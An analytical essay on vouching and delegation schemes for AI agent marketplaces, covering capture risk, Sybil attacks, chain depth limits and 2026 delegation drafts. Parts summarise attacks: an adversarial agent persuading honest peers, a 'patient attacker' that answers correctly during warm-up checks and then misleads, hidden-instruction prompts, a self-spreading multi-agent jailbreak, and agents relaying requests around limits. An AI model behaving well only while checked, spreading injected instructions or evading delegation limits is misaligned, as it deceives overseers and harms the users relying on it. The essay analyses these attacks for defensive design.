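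Abedini and colleagues then tested the theory on six language models, using 200 multiple-choice questions, 100 on common sense and 100 on choosing the right software tool. They gave one agent in each group a wrong answer and instructions to defend it through ten rounds. The other agents were honest and did not know the attacker was there. They measured the attack's success by how many honest agents started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, counting only questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker.

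In groups of six, the attacker succeeded 65% of the time from the centre of a star, 33% in a fully connected group and 24% from the edge of a star, which is the order the theory predicts. The percentages are also close to the shares above, but this is partly luck, since a share of average opinion is different from a rate of changed answers. The agents never calculated anything with the formula, but when it was fitted to their stated opinions, it accounted for between 85% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the type of question.

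For vouching, the dangerous position is the edge of a star network, where a voucher gets its information about newcomers from a single directory or well-connected peer and has nothing to check that information against. A voucher may also be easier to persuade than the agents in the experiment, because they often had the right answer beforehand, while a voucher starts with no information about a stranger. However, a voucher can test the stranger instead of debating. Making agents more stubborn also helps, but Abedini and colleagues warn that it makes honest agreement harder to reach.

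### Earning trust in order to abuse it

The same researchers tried a defence that adjusts trust. The group's operator includes some questions it knows the answers to, and scores each agent on the answer it gives before hearing from the others. The operator then attaches a trust weight to each agent's messages and tells the receiving agents to put the high-trust view ahead of a simple majority.

In the warm-up version, agents answer ten questions before the real work starts. An agent's weight is its accuracy squared, so 80% correct gives a weight of 0.64, and the weights then stay fixed. A second version combines the warm-up with updates on a random fifth of the later questions. Against both, Abedini and colleagues tried a patient attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly and only then began to mislead the group. These are the attacker's success rates:

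| Model | No defence | Warm-up, ordinary attacker | Warm-up, patient attacker | Warm-up and random checks, patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Fixed weights were worse than no defence against a patient attacker for every model, because the honest agents were told to believe whoever had scored well. Random checks undid much of the damage, but for three of the five models the attacker still did better than it had with no defence. This was a worst case, because the attacker knew exactly when the warm-up ended. Even so, a vouch with no expiry date resembles a fixed weight, because the agent keeps the trust it earned when it knew someone was checking.

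People have carried out the same attack, most famously on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in many Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan submitted a first patch in October 2021 and did useful work for more than two years. In 2022 several other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, complained about slow progress and pressed the overworked maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing official releases. The February 2024 release contained a backdoor that could have let the attacker run commands on some machines through SSH, the usual program for remote logins. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it a month later while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than they should.

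Anyone who had vouched for Jia Tan in 2023 based on past patches would have described those patches accurately. The main warning was the pressure on Collin, which came from other accounts. Freund caught the attack by noticing what the software did, which suggests monitoring how vouchers use their rights, even when they have good records.

The Jia Tan case involved people, and AI agents would probably make the same strategy easier. Jia Tan had to work on one project for years, while one attacker could run many well-behaved agents and build up all their records at the same time.

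### The missing experiment

None of these experiments asked an agent to vouch for another, and it isn't clear whether any experiment has. In March 2025, *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* reported finding no research devoted strictly to evaluating the trustworthiness of interactions between agents. The field has grown quickly since then, so such research may now exist without being widely known.

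This estimate could be too high or too low. An agent that runs a peer's command may still refuse to vouch for a stranger, especially if its instructions explain what a vouch means. But a model trained to refuse dangerous commands might agree to vouch, because signing a short statement doesn't resemble running malware.

The experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give an agent a stream of applicants, including some the researchers know to be bad, and count the vouches it signs for the bad ones. In some cases they would apply hidden instructions or persuasion, and in others no pressure. The operator of a vouching scheme can run the same test as a regular drill, without telling the vouchers which applicants are fake.

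### Arriving at a planning figure

The probability of capture, p, depends on the event and period chosen, such as a voucher signing at least one vouch for an attacker within 30 days. Drills with bad applicants estimate the chance of failure per attempt. If a voucher rejects all n bad applicants, its operator can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than about 3/n of similar ones. After 100 drills without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

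If s is the failure rate per attempt and an attacker makes m independent attempts in the period, then:

p = 1 − (1 − s)^m

With s = 3% and four attempts a month, p is about 11%. Real attackers will look for wordings the drills did not include, so s should be higher than the rate measured in the drills.

The number of attempts is harder to estimate. SmarterArticles cites a report by the security company Check Point in which detections of hidden instructions rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed. At that rate, an agent that handled a thousand prompts a month would receive about ten containing hidden instructions. But the figure includes failed attempts, and few of the attempts would have been aimed at getting a vouch.

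Drills can't measure the risk from stolen keys, bought vouches or changes of owner, so the designer must use incident records or guess. Suppose the monthly guesses are 0.5% for stolen keys, 2% for hidden instructions, 1% for persuasion, 0.5% for bought vouches and 1% for a change of model or owner. If these guesses are right, the combined monthly risk is at most 5% by the sum-of-failures rule. A risk of 5% every month reaches 46% over a year if the months are independent, which is a good reason to state the period when quoting p.

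The risk of betrayal can't be expressed as a monthly rate, because the attacker chooses the moment and will probably wait until the right to vouch is worth using. Monthly checks on Jia Tan's contributions could have found nothing wrong for over two years. The safest approach is to assume that some vouchers with excellent records belong to attackers, and to test whether the scheme remains secure in that case.

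Nobody has measured how often vouchers are captured, and the evidence doesn't support any single estimate. A designer would do better to test a scheme at several rates, perhaps 1%, 5% and 20% a month, than to accept one that is safe only at 1%.

### Why captures come in groups

Even a good estimate of p can mislead an analyst who treats vouchers as independent. Agents built on the same model share its weaknesses, and agents with the same operator may also share an administrator account, a memory store or a key server, so one break-in captures them all.

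Captures can also spread. A compromised agent can pass the attack to its peers inside its normal messages, and the attacker needs no access to the channels between them, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). The survey's most extreme example is the Agent Smith experiment by Gu and colleagues (2024), in which one doctored image spread from agent to agent in a simulation and reached around a million of them.

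A simple way to allow for this is to split the risk in two. Let c be the chance of a shared event that captures every voucher in a group, and q the chance that an attacker captures a particular voucher if no such event happens. Then:

p = c + (1 − c) × q

With c = 2% and q = 3%, p is 4.9%. This is what it means for ten vouchers, compared with ten independent ones that have the same p:

| | Independent | Shared model or operator |
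|---|---|---|
| Average number captured | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Chance of at least one capture | 40% | 28% |
| Chance that all ten are captured | Less than one in a trillion | 2% |

On average, both groups lose the same number of vouchers, and the group with the shared risk is more likely to lose none. But it also has a one-in-fifty chance of losing every voucher at once, in which case asking for two or three vouches would not help. Independent vouchers would almost never all be captured together.

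Choosing vouchers with different models and operators lowers c, but probably not to zero. In the peer test by Lupinacci and colleagues, one prompt worked on all 18 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. The operator of a scheme can check for shared weaknesses in its own drills by recording which vouchers fail on the same fake applicant. If vouchers with different models keep failing together, they belong in the same group when calculating c.

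## Counting the agents one compromised voucher can admit

A vouching scheme can be dangerous even if each voucher is hard to compromise, because the number of vouchers grows quickly with depth. Suppose the root of the marketplace checks only 5 agents and vouches for them, each of those may vouch for 5 more, and so on. The marketplace can grow to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 agents with a maximum depth of 3, and to 780 with a maximum depth of 4.

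If every voucher may vouch for b agents (with b greater than 1) and the maximum depth is d, the total is:

N(b, d) = b + b² + … + b^d = b(b^d − 1) / (b − 1)

Agents at the maximum depth can't vouch for anyone, so the number of vouchers, not counting the root, is N(b, d − 1). That makes 30 vouchers at a maximum depth of 3 and 155 at a maximum depth of 4. The trust surface includes every accepted agent, but a captured agent can admit others only if it is a voucher.

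### The chance of a capture and what it yields

Exposure has two parts: how likely an attacker is to capture some voucher, and how many identities that voucher can then admit. If p is the monthly chance of capturing a given voucher, estimated as in the previous section, and captures are independent, then:

chance of at least one capture = 1 − (1 − p)^N(b, d − 1)

With p = 1%, this comes to 26% for 30 vouchers and 79% for 155.

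A captured agent at depth k can admit up to N(b, d − k) identities, counting those that its vouchees admit in turn. With a maximum depth of 3, an agent at depth 1 can admit 5 + 25 = 30, and an agent at depth 2 can admit 5. These figures assume the attacker can fill every place below the captured voucher, either because the places are empty or because the voucher can withdraw old vouches and issue new ones.

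Multiplying each voucher's yield by p and adding up gives the average number of false identities:

p × [b × N(b, d − 1) + b² × N(b, d − 2) + … + b^(d − 1) × N(b, 1)]

The result is slightly too high, because it counts a place twice if the attacker captures two vouchers above it.

| Maximum depth | Accepted agents | Vouchers | Chance of a capture, p = 1% | Chance of a capture, p = 5% | Most that one capture can admit | Average false identities, p = 1% |
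|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 5 | 5% | 23% | 5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 155 | 30 | 26% | 79% | 30 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 780 | 155 | 79% | Over 99.9% | 155 | 21.5 |

Going from depth 3 to depth 4 makes the marketplace five times as large but multiplies the average number of false identities by nearly eight. The average understates the risk when attackers can choose their target, since they will choose an agent at depth 1.

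Shared weaknesses make captures rarer but larger. If all 30 vouchers could only be captured together, with a 1% chance of that happening, the chance of a capture would fall from 26% to 1%, but a capture would let the attacker fill all 150 places below depth 1.

The total is bounded only if both breadth and depth are capped. Without a breadth cap, one compromised voucher can admit any number of identities directly. With a breadth cap of five but no depth cap, it can admit five identities, which can admit 25, which can admit 125, and so on without limit.

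### Identities that vouch for one another

Requiring several vouches for each agent helps the attacker instead of limiting the damage if the rule counts vouches from anybody. Someone with n identities can make each of them vouch for all the others, which gives every identity n − 1 vouches. With ten identities, each has nine vouches, while an honest newcomer like C may have only one.

Identities are easy to make in bulk. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues) reports that one Ethereum transaction registered 182 agents under ERC-8004, and that batches accounted for 48% of the 32,343 agents registered on Ethereum by mid-May 2026. Much of this batch registration may have been innocent, since some platforms register agents for their users. Even so, the number of agents is a poor measure of the number of independent owners.

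A stricter rule requires some number q of vouches from agents that the scheme has already accepted. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which gave the attack its name, examines this rule for peer-to-peer networks. The paper distinguishes entities, the actual participants, from identities, the names they present. In its model, no central authority confirms that each entity has only one identity. The other assumptions favor the defenders, since every honest message arrives and nobody can break the cryptography.

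In such a network, two identities can prove that they are separate entities only by doing something that one entity could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Douceur proves four limits on what this can achieve:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can present at least ρ identities.
- If the tests don't all happen at once, an attacker can present any number of identities, using the same resources for each test in turn.
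- If q vouches from accepted identities are enough for admission, a group of f attackers can present any number of identities, provided that f is at least q or that the group's resources match those of q + f of the weakest participants.
- If honest participants don't coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest attacker can obtain one identity for every q honest participants, by presenting a different identity to each group of q.

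By the last result, with 30 honest vouchers and q = 3, one weak attacker gets ten identities accepted. Because a new identity needs only three vouchers, those ten can then vouch for as many others as the attacker likes.

Douceur concludes that a system without an authority can prevent the attack only if all participants have nearly identical resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and the number of vouches required exceeds the number of failures in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for large networks. They are no more realistic for AI agents, which may run on a laptop or in a data centre.

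A root can act as an authority, but only near the top of the chain. If it confirms that its five agents have five different owners, Douceur's result doesn't apply to those five. But when A vouches for B further down, A may not know whether B's owner already has twenty other agents in the marketplace. As *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out, Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each entity gets only one identity, and in practice someone has to check manually or in person.

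Requiring several vouches still helps when captures are independent. With p = 1%, an attacker has about a 0.3% chance of capturing at least three of 30 vouchers, compared with 26% for at least one. With 155 vouchers, the chance of capturing at least three is 20%. An attacker who captures three can admit unlimited false identities if there are no caps, just as with one captured voucher when only one vouch is required.

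### Which trust metrics resist false identities

A trust metric can use the whole graph instead of counting vouches. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) identifies which metrics resist false identities on a static graph, a snapshot in which honest participants don't react. The paper is about reputation systems in general, not AI agents.

The crucial property is symmetry. A metric is symmetric if its scores depend only on the shape of the graph, so renaming the agents doesn't change their scores. PageRank, the formula Google first used to rank web pages, is symmetric, whereas a metric that measures trust outward from a chosen root is asymmetric because it treats the root differently from other agents.

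Loiseau's lecture notes *Network Economics* (2016) state the results using two definitions of resistance. The attacker may create extra identities and divide the trust it receives from outside among them, as long as the total stays the same.

- A metric is value-sybilproof if none of the attacker's identities can score higher than the attacker did originally.
- A metric is rank-sybilproof if none of them can draw level with or overtake an honest agent that originally ranked above the attacker.

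No symmetric metric is rank-sybilproof, except trivial ones that rank everyone equally. Suppose an honest agent W outranks the attacker. The attacker can build a fake copy of the entire network, including a fake W. Because the copy has the same structure as the original, a symmetric metric must give the fake W the same score as the real one, so the attacker now controls an identity that ranks equally with W. Loiseau adds that the impossibility holds even if the attacker can create only one extra identity.

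Metrics with a root can do better. Maximum flow treats each vouch as a pipe with limited capacity and scores an agent by how much could flow to it from the root. It is value-sybilproof but not rank-sybilproof, because an attacker can lower another agent's score by cutting off flow that passed through the attacker. PathRank, which ranks agents by their shortest path from the root, is both value-sybilproof and rank-sybilproof.

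PathRank can still be unsafe for admitting agents. Suppose an attacker captures B, at depth 2, and uses it to vouch for a thousand copies of C. Every copy sits at depth 3, so none ranks above B and PathRank passes both tests, but a marketplace that accepts everyone up to depth 3 will admit all thousand. In *SoK*, an October 2026 survey of the infrastructure for agent economies, Sun, Xiong and colleagues point out that Cheng and Friedman's result likewise limits the value of each alias but not the combined influence of all of them.

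Maximum flow has this problem too if the marketplace scores each agent separately. If the only vouch leading to the attacker has a capacity of 10, each of a thousand identities can score 10. Their total is limited only if they have to share that 10. *AgentValve* applies this principle to payments between AI agents by reserving capacity along the path whenever it approves a payment. In its example, two vouches of capacity 10 lead from honest agents to an attacker, who has also created links of capacity 1,000 among fake identities. The honest agents can still lose at most 20 at any one time, because every payment to the attacker must cross one of those two vouches.

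### False identities in deployed registries

Sun and colleagues assessed 12 systems and standards for agent economies, along with some older mechanisms. They found that registries and credentials, such as ERC-8004, tie an identity to a key or an address, but that this alone does not limit the influence someone can gain by creating more identities.

Sun and colleagues name two partial exceptions, both of which weight influence by money. Kleros, which settles disputes with juries, selects jurors in proportion to the money they have staked, so splitting a fixed stake among many identities gains nothing. Bittensor, a network that pays for machine-learning work, also weights influence by stake, but only validators with enough stake get a permit to take part. Sun and colleagues therefore credit it with resistance only among those validators. Neither system can detect whether two identities have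 the same owner, and a rich attacker can still buy influence.

Xiong and colleagues measured how much coordinated reviewing took place under ERC-8004 up to 13 May 2026. They traced each reviewer's wallet to whoever first funded it and treated wallets with the same first funder as a possible group.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
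| Share of scored feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing it | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

One fake top rating was enough to push the median agent's score past 90, so the last row is just the fee for submitting one rating. The only built-in defence stops owners and operators from rating their own agents, and an owner can get around it by using a new wallet.

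The percentages are probably less reliable than the costs. A common funder suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, because unrelated people may withdraw their first funds from the same exchange. Xiong and colleagues call the groups "candidate" campaigns, although they also found that reviewers in the largest groups moved from agent to agent, giving the same scores and labels, which looks automated. The method would also miss an attacker who funds each wallet from a different source.

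A raw count can mislead even when no identities are false. In a smaller sample, the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum, Sun and colleagues matched 980 feedback records, and a single reviewer had issued 645 of them.

A registry of vouches that counted every address equally would have the same weakness as these ratings. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each principal, meaning the person or company behind a set of addresses, and capping what each group of wallets funded from the same source can contribute. A vouching scheme could do the same by applying its breadth limit to each owner instead of each agent.

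### Importing another community's list

A community can also extend its trust without issuing new vouches, by accepting everyone on another community's list. The best-known tool that allows this is Vouch, a system for open-source contributors. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the Ghostty terminal program, released it in February 2026, when many projects were receiving large amounts of poor AI-generated code.

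According to the system's own description, *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026), contributors need a vouch to take part in any activity a project chooses to restrict, and the project can denounce people to block them. The list is a plain text file with one username per line and an optional platform name and comment. It has no standard fields for the purpose, evidence or expiry of a vouch.

According to *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* (It's FOSS), only people with write access to a project can vouch, and those they vouch for can't vouch for others. But the default settings also accept commands from people with GitHub's "triage" role, who can manage issues but not change code. Projects can change these rules. In *Vouch*, Willison (2026) quotes Hashimoto's explanation: "I'm not the value police for the world."

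If we treat a project's maintainers as roots, every chain within that project has a depth of 1, which is about as safe as vouching can be. But a project can also configure Vouch to read other projects' lists, and Hashimoto hopes these lists will form a web of trust.

Suppose a project has 3 people who can vouch and 40 approved contributors, and it imports the lists of five similar projects. It may now accept 240 contributors, and 18 people can add to that number. If an attacker has a p = 1% chance of capturing each person, the chance of capturing at least one rises from 3% to 17%. If each imported list also imports five more, 93 people can admit contributors and the chance reaches 61%. A breadth limit that counted each import as one vouch would count only five vouches.

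An obvious criticism of Vouch is that a skilled manipulator could talk their way onto the list. Getting on is deliberately easy. For Hashimoto's own projects, people only need to introduce themselves and describe how they would like to contribute. According to It's FOSS, Hashimoto's answer is that a vouch doesn't let anyone merge code, because reviewers still have to do that.

This is a good answer for a single project that wants to keep out careless submissions, but it is less convincing for shared lists. Hashimoto describes the web of trust as covering people "already proven to be trustworthy" in another project, but they may have shown only that they can write a polite introduction, which any current language model can do. A project that imports the list and gives vouched contributors extra privileges would be relying on a check of trustworthiness that nobody made.

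The answer applies even less well to AI agents. If a vouch lets an agent spend money or admit others, there may be no reviewer to stop the agent before it does damage. Vouch also exempts bots from its checks, which is reasonable for bots a project has installed itself but would defeat the purpose of a scheme for agents.

Sharing denunciations is also risky, because a compromised maintainer in one project could denounce honest contributors and get them blocked in every project that reads the shared list.

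### Computing exposure from a real graph

Real graphs are uneven, so the formulas for a full tree give only a ceiling. The following procedure uses the vouches that actually exist.

1. Choose one purpose, such as booking hotels, and collect every unexpired vouch that covers it. Replace each imported list with the agents on it and everyone who can add to it.
2. Follow the vouches outward from the roots. For each agent with the right to vouch, record r, the number of further links the rules allow below it. If several paths reach the same agent, use the highest value, as an attacker would.
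3. Count each voucher's unused vouches, u. If withdrawing a vouch frees a place for another, set u to the full breadth limit, b.
4. Calculate how many identities the voucher could admit: u × (1 + b + … + b^(r − 1)). If either breadth or depth has no limit, write "unlimited".
5. Group vouchers that share an owner, model or key server, and choose several values of p.
6. Calculate the chance of at least one capture, the average number of false identities, and the largest number that one voucher or one group could admit.

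Here is a small marketplace with b = 5 and a maximum depth of 3. The root has vouched for A and F. A has vouched for B, G and H, but H has no right to vouch for others.

| Voucher | Depth | Links allowed below (r) | Unused vouches (u) | Identities it could admit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 × (1 + 5) = 12 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 × (1 + 5) = 30 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| G | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

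With p = 1% and independent captures, the chance of at least one capture is 3.9%, and the average number of false identities is 0.46. F is the worst single agent to capture. It has never vouched for anyone, so it might look harmless in a list of active vouchers. If A and B have the same operator, one break-in yields 16 false identities.

If vouchers can reuse withdrawn vouches, A can admit 30 identities, and B and G can admit 5 each, which raises the average to about 0.7.

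For a large graph with many shared owners and models, simulation is easier than working out every combination. The designer draws a random set of captures, including those through a shared owner or model, and adds up the identities the captured vouchers could admit, counting each place only once. The designer repeats this several thousand times. The worst 1% of runs matter more than the average because they show the shared failures. An "unlimited" entry should stay "unlimited" in the results, because if one imported community has no caps, a single captured voucher there can admit any number of identities, however strict the marketplace's own limits are.

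## Limiting how long a chain may grow

The marketplace can be held to a maximum depth of 3, and so to 155 agents, only if each vouch has a field for how many links may follow it and whoever relies on the chain checks it. Certificates and keys have had fields like this for decades. Their designers disagreed about whether a numeric limit was a good idea, and people writing specifications for AI agents had the same argument in 2026.

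### Counting links in X.509 and OpenPGP

Browsers identify websites by X.509 certificates, which certificate authorities sign. An authority can also certify an intermediate, a second authority that can itself certify others. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) sets the rules for these chains. An authority's certificate may include a path length, the largest number of intermediates that may follow it in a valid chain. The last certificate doesn't count towards this number.

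Suppose the root certifies A with a path length of 1, A certifies B, B certifies C, and C certifies D. A verifier can check the chain from the top with a counter:

1. A's certificate sets the counter to 1.
2. B is an intermediate, because another certificate follows it. The counter is above zero, so B passes and the counter drops to 0.
3. C is an intermediate too, but the counter is already at 0. The check fails, and the verifier rejects the chain.

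A chain ending at C would pass. Nothing prevented C from signing D's certificate, and the signature is genuine, so the limit works only if verifiers reject chains that exceed it. Pigweed's copy of the tests for Mbed TLS, a cryptographic library, includes a chain of exactly this shape that must fail verification.

The path length does not count "self-issued" certificates, which an authority issues to itself, for example when it changes keys. *path length constraint* (blaufish, 2025) warns that attackers can use this exemption to bypass the limit. Programmers have also misapplied the exemption. BoringSSL's *crypto/x509* records a fix to Google's cryptographic library, which had ignored the path length written in a self-issued intermediate certificate. A vouching scheme for agents should have no such exemption, because an agent that could vouch for copies of itself without using up a link could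 create Sybil identities at any depth.

OpenPGP sets the limit on chain length in the signature that makes someone a trusted introducer. According to the Linux Foundation's *pgp web of trust delegated trust and keyservers*, a level 1 signature means that the signer accepts keys the introducer certifies, and a level 2 signature also lets the introducer appoint other introducers. Sequoia PGP describes each higher level as one more "hop". The field goes up to 255, which is no limit in practice. *Scoped trust (signatures)*, a message on the OpenPGP mailing list, describes using 255 to imitate a hierarchy of certificate authorities. GnuPG also applies its own maximum, five certifications by default.

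### Why SPKI chose yes or no

The Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI) was an experimental 1990s design for certificates that grant permissions. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) describes how the SPKI working group split into three camps over delegation.

One camp wanted no control over delegation, because a keyholder who may use a permission but not pass it on can still lend out the key or run a proxy that signs requests for someone else. They argued that a ban on delegation would therefore be ineffective and might encourage bad security habits.

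Another camp wanted a yes-or-no setting for whether a permission can be passed on. In its example, the US Commerce Department authorises manufacturers to declare cryptographic software exportable. The department wants a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer, so it needs a way to stop manufacturers from passing the permission on.

The third camp wanted a numeric limit on the chain's depth, to keep a permission from spreading too far. This was the original design, but the group rejected it for two reasons. Nobody could predict the right depth, since a user can always need one more level, such as a temporary signing key for a laptop. SPKI also didn't limit how many others each holder could pass a permission to, so a limit on depth would not control the spread tightly.

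The group chose a yes-or-no control. It accepted that the proxy argument had "logical appeal", but assumed that users would value their keys too much to lend them, or that hardware would prevent copying. A lack of network connections might also hinder proxies, but this obstacle would rarely apply to AI agents because they are almost always connected.

Depth is probably even harder to predict for AI agents, because they can create helpers in the middle of a task. The point about breadth is true, but it is a reason to limit both breadth and depth. For vouching, both points matter less than the weakness of a yes-or-no setting, which lets the root choose only between a depth of 1 and no limit. If the root lets A pass on the right to vouch, a captured A can pass it to B, B to C, and so on without end. A numeric limit prevents this because A cannot give B more links than A has left.

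Ellison's group also saw no benefit in letting someone delegate a permission but not use it, because that person could create a second key and delegate to it. Similarly, an agent trusted to judge booking agents, but not to book, can vouch for a copy of itself. Separating the two kinds of trust protects against honest agents that are bad at one of the jobs, but not against dishonest ones.

### Limits in the agent specifications of 2026

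Sporny (2026) reports second-hand that by June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, had more than 30 proposals for agent identity or delegation. The limits below come from specifications that mostly concern delegation, so they restrict how far a permission can be passed on, but a vouching scheme could use the same fields.

Vouch Protocol, which is unrelated to Mitchell Hashimoto's Vouch, lets agents sign their actions and show who authorised them. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as a personal project of Ramprasad Gaddam, an engineering director. The protocol has three levels of conformance, and its *Three deployment tiers, one protocol* requires a "five-link depth bound" from the second level up.

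*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) sets a maximum chain length in the first token, forbids later tokens from raising it, and recommends a low value, "e.g. 5". In *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026), each delegation states how many more links are allowed, from 0 to 255, and this number must fall by at least one at each step.

*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) lets each verifier set the maximum chain length and requires it to reject a longer chain before reading any of its contents. This saves work as well as limiting trust. According to a comment in *chain.rs*, a file in idprova_core, which is part of another delegation system, attackers could overload a verifier with very deep chains because the work of checking a chain grows with the square of its length. At that rate, a chain of 100 links takes a hundred times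 as much work to check as a chain of ten.

Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026) has a rule on child agents that limits their privilege but sets no maximum depth. Agents run in one of four rings, from Ring 0, which controls the system, to Ring 3, which is read-only. A child agent may have no more privilege than its parent's current ring allows. It may have the same privilege, so under this rule a Ring 2 agent can have a Ring 2 child, which can have another, and so on indefinitely. The current ring includes temporary promotions, which last five minutes by default. Anyone adopting the rule should check that a child created during a promotion loses the added privilege when its parent does.

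| Specification | Depth limit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Vouch Protocol | Five links | Draft report, proposed to a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) community group in May 2026 |
| Asor | Set at the start of the chain, with 5 as an example | Individual draft, expires 7 March 2027 |
| Pidlisnyi | 0 to 255 remaining links | Individual draft, expires 19 January 2027 |
| Hassan | Set by each verifier | Individual draft, expires 6 March 2027 |
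| Microsoft | No number in the rule on child agents | Draft dated 17 May 2026 |

None of these is a standard. Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews it.

The number five recurs in GnuPG, Vouch Protocol and Asor's draft, but that isn't evidence that five is safe. If each agent vouches for five others, a maximum depth of five allows 3,905 agents. GnuPG's default also comes from a system in which people sign keys one at a time, often after meeting in person.

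Copying a number from one specification to another is risky because they count differently. These settings all allow root → A → B → C and nothing further:

| Scheme | Where the number goes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| X.509 | A's certificate | 1 |
| OpenPGP | The root's trust signature on A | 2 |
| Pidlisnyi | The root's delegation to A | 2 |
| Asor | The root's token for A | 3 |

A designer who put Asor's 3 into an X.509 certificate would get a maximum depth of 5.

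### Karp's objection

Gaddam presented the Vouch Protocol draft to the W3C group on 31 May 2026. Alan Karp, who has worked on delegation for decades, replied that limiting the depth of delegation was a common error. In Karp's (2026) example, agent A is at the end of the permitted chain and can both query and update some data. It needs help from agent B, which only has to query the data. Because A is not allowed to delegate, it relays B's requests without checking them. Those requests go out with all of A's permissions, including permission to update. The system would have been safer if A could have delegated only the query permission.

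The log also wrongly lists A as the source of every request. The *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, edited by Karp, describes two ways around a limit on chain length: sharing a secret and relaying requests. Neither leaves a record of who was responsible.

In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, Karp adds that setting a limit presumes knowing how other organisations work. A maximum of 3 links may suit everyone until one company adds a security check that needs an extra link. Karp would replace the ban with a request, "Please do not delegate", and let agents delegate anyway if they give a reason. The logged exceptions would show where the policy needs to change.

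The no-control camp had made the proxy argument in 1999, but this time the specification's editor accepted it. Gaddam (2026) replied on 2 June that Karp was right and proposed two replacements for version 1.7. The first would require each delegation to be smaller than its parent in at least one respect (action, target, resource, time, rate or policy) and larger in none. The second would still let verifiers refuse long chains to save work, but they would have to give length as the reason, so that agents would learn to narrow their permissions earlier instead of relaying. Sporny, the draft's co-author, also agreed with Karp. The project's page on conformance levels lists the five-link bound and doesn't mention the proposal.

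In practice, the narrowing rule might not end chains soon enough, though Gaddam expected it to end them naturally once nothing was left to remove. Gaddam asked whether someone could cut the rate by one and keep all the real power. Similarly, if each link shortens a one-hour permission by only a second, the chain can run to about 3,600 links.

Requiring each delegation to make a real cut in actions or resources would end chains sooner, but it would bring back Karp's problem in a milder form. An agent with read-only access to a single file would have nothing to cut, so it could not delegate and would have to relay if it needed help. The helper would get no extra access, but it would still be missing from the log.

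### Whether the objection applies to vouching

Suppose C is at the maximum depth and cannot vouch, but needs help from D, which the marketplace hasn't accepted. C can take a booking job, pass it to D and return the result as its own. The record then omits D, as it omitted B in Karp's example. The client may have chosen C because of its 200 test bookings, none of which tested D. If D cheats, C takes the blame and D can look for another agent to work through.

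However, D gains much less from this than from a vouch. It can reach clients only through C, cannot vouch for anyone, and loses its access when C does. It also shares C's limits. If each agent may make twenty requests an hour, as in MolTrust's sample credential, C and all its hidden helpers can make only twenty in total, while thirty identities admitted through a captured voucher could make 600.

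Blind relaying gives D access only to what C's vouch covers, which might be just hotel bookings. Sharing C's key would be worse, because D could then sign anything in C's name. To make the key hard to share, Vouch Protocol keeps it in a "sidecar", a separate program that signs on the agent's behalf. The sidecar does not prevent relaying.

Vouching also has a workaround that Karp's example doesn't cover. C can ask B, which is one step higher and still has the right to vouch, to vouch for D. If B agrees on C's word alone, D enters at depth 3:

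recorded: root → A → B → D

actual: root → A → B → C → D

B then appears to have examined D, when only C did. A depth limit could lead honest agents to create this false impression, since C has a real need and B may have unused vouches. The evidence field offers some protection, because B would have to attach a test that it ran itself.

On balance, the objection is strong against limits on delegation but much weaker against limits on vouching. A relayed request can do everything a delegated permission could have done, but an agent working through a front has no standing of its own and cannot admit others. A scheme could therefore let accepted agents delegate narrow tasks as far down as they need, with every helper named in the record, and still limit how far the right to vouch can be passed on. C could then use D openly without making D a member of the marketplace.

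These arguments lack data on how often agents that reach a limit relay. Karp cites years of consulting, which presumably involved mostly human workarounds. Bucci and colleagues write that AI agents have been known to get around rules to finish a task, which makes relaying plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

### Letting trust fade with distance

A scheme can reduce an agent's score with every link instead of stopping the chain at a fixed depth. If each link keeps a fraction δ of the trust, an agent at depth d scores δ^d. With δ = 0.8, the scores are 0.80, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 and 0.33 for depths 1 to 5.

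If everyone uses the same threshold, this is equivalent to a hard limit. A threshold of 0.5, for example, accepts agents down to depth 3. The advantage is that clients can set different thresholds for different risks. With the same δ, a threshold of 0.7 for payments allows only depth 1, while 0.3 for price enquiries allows depth 5.

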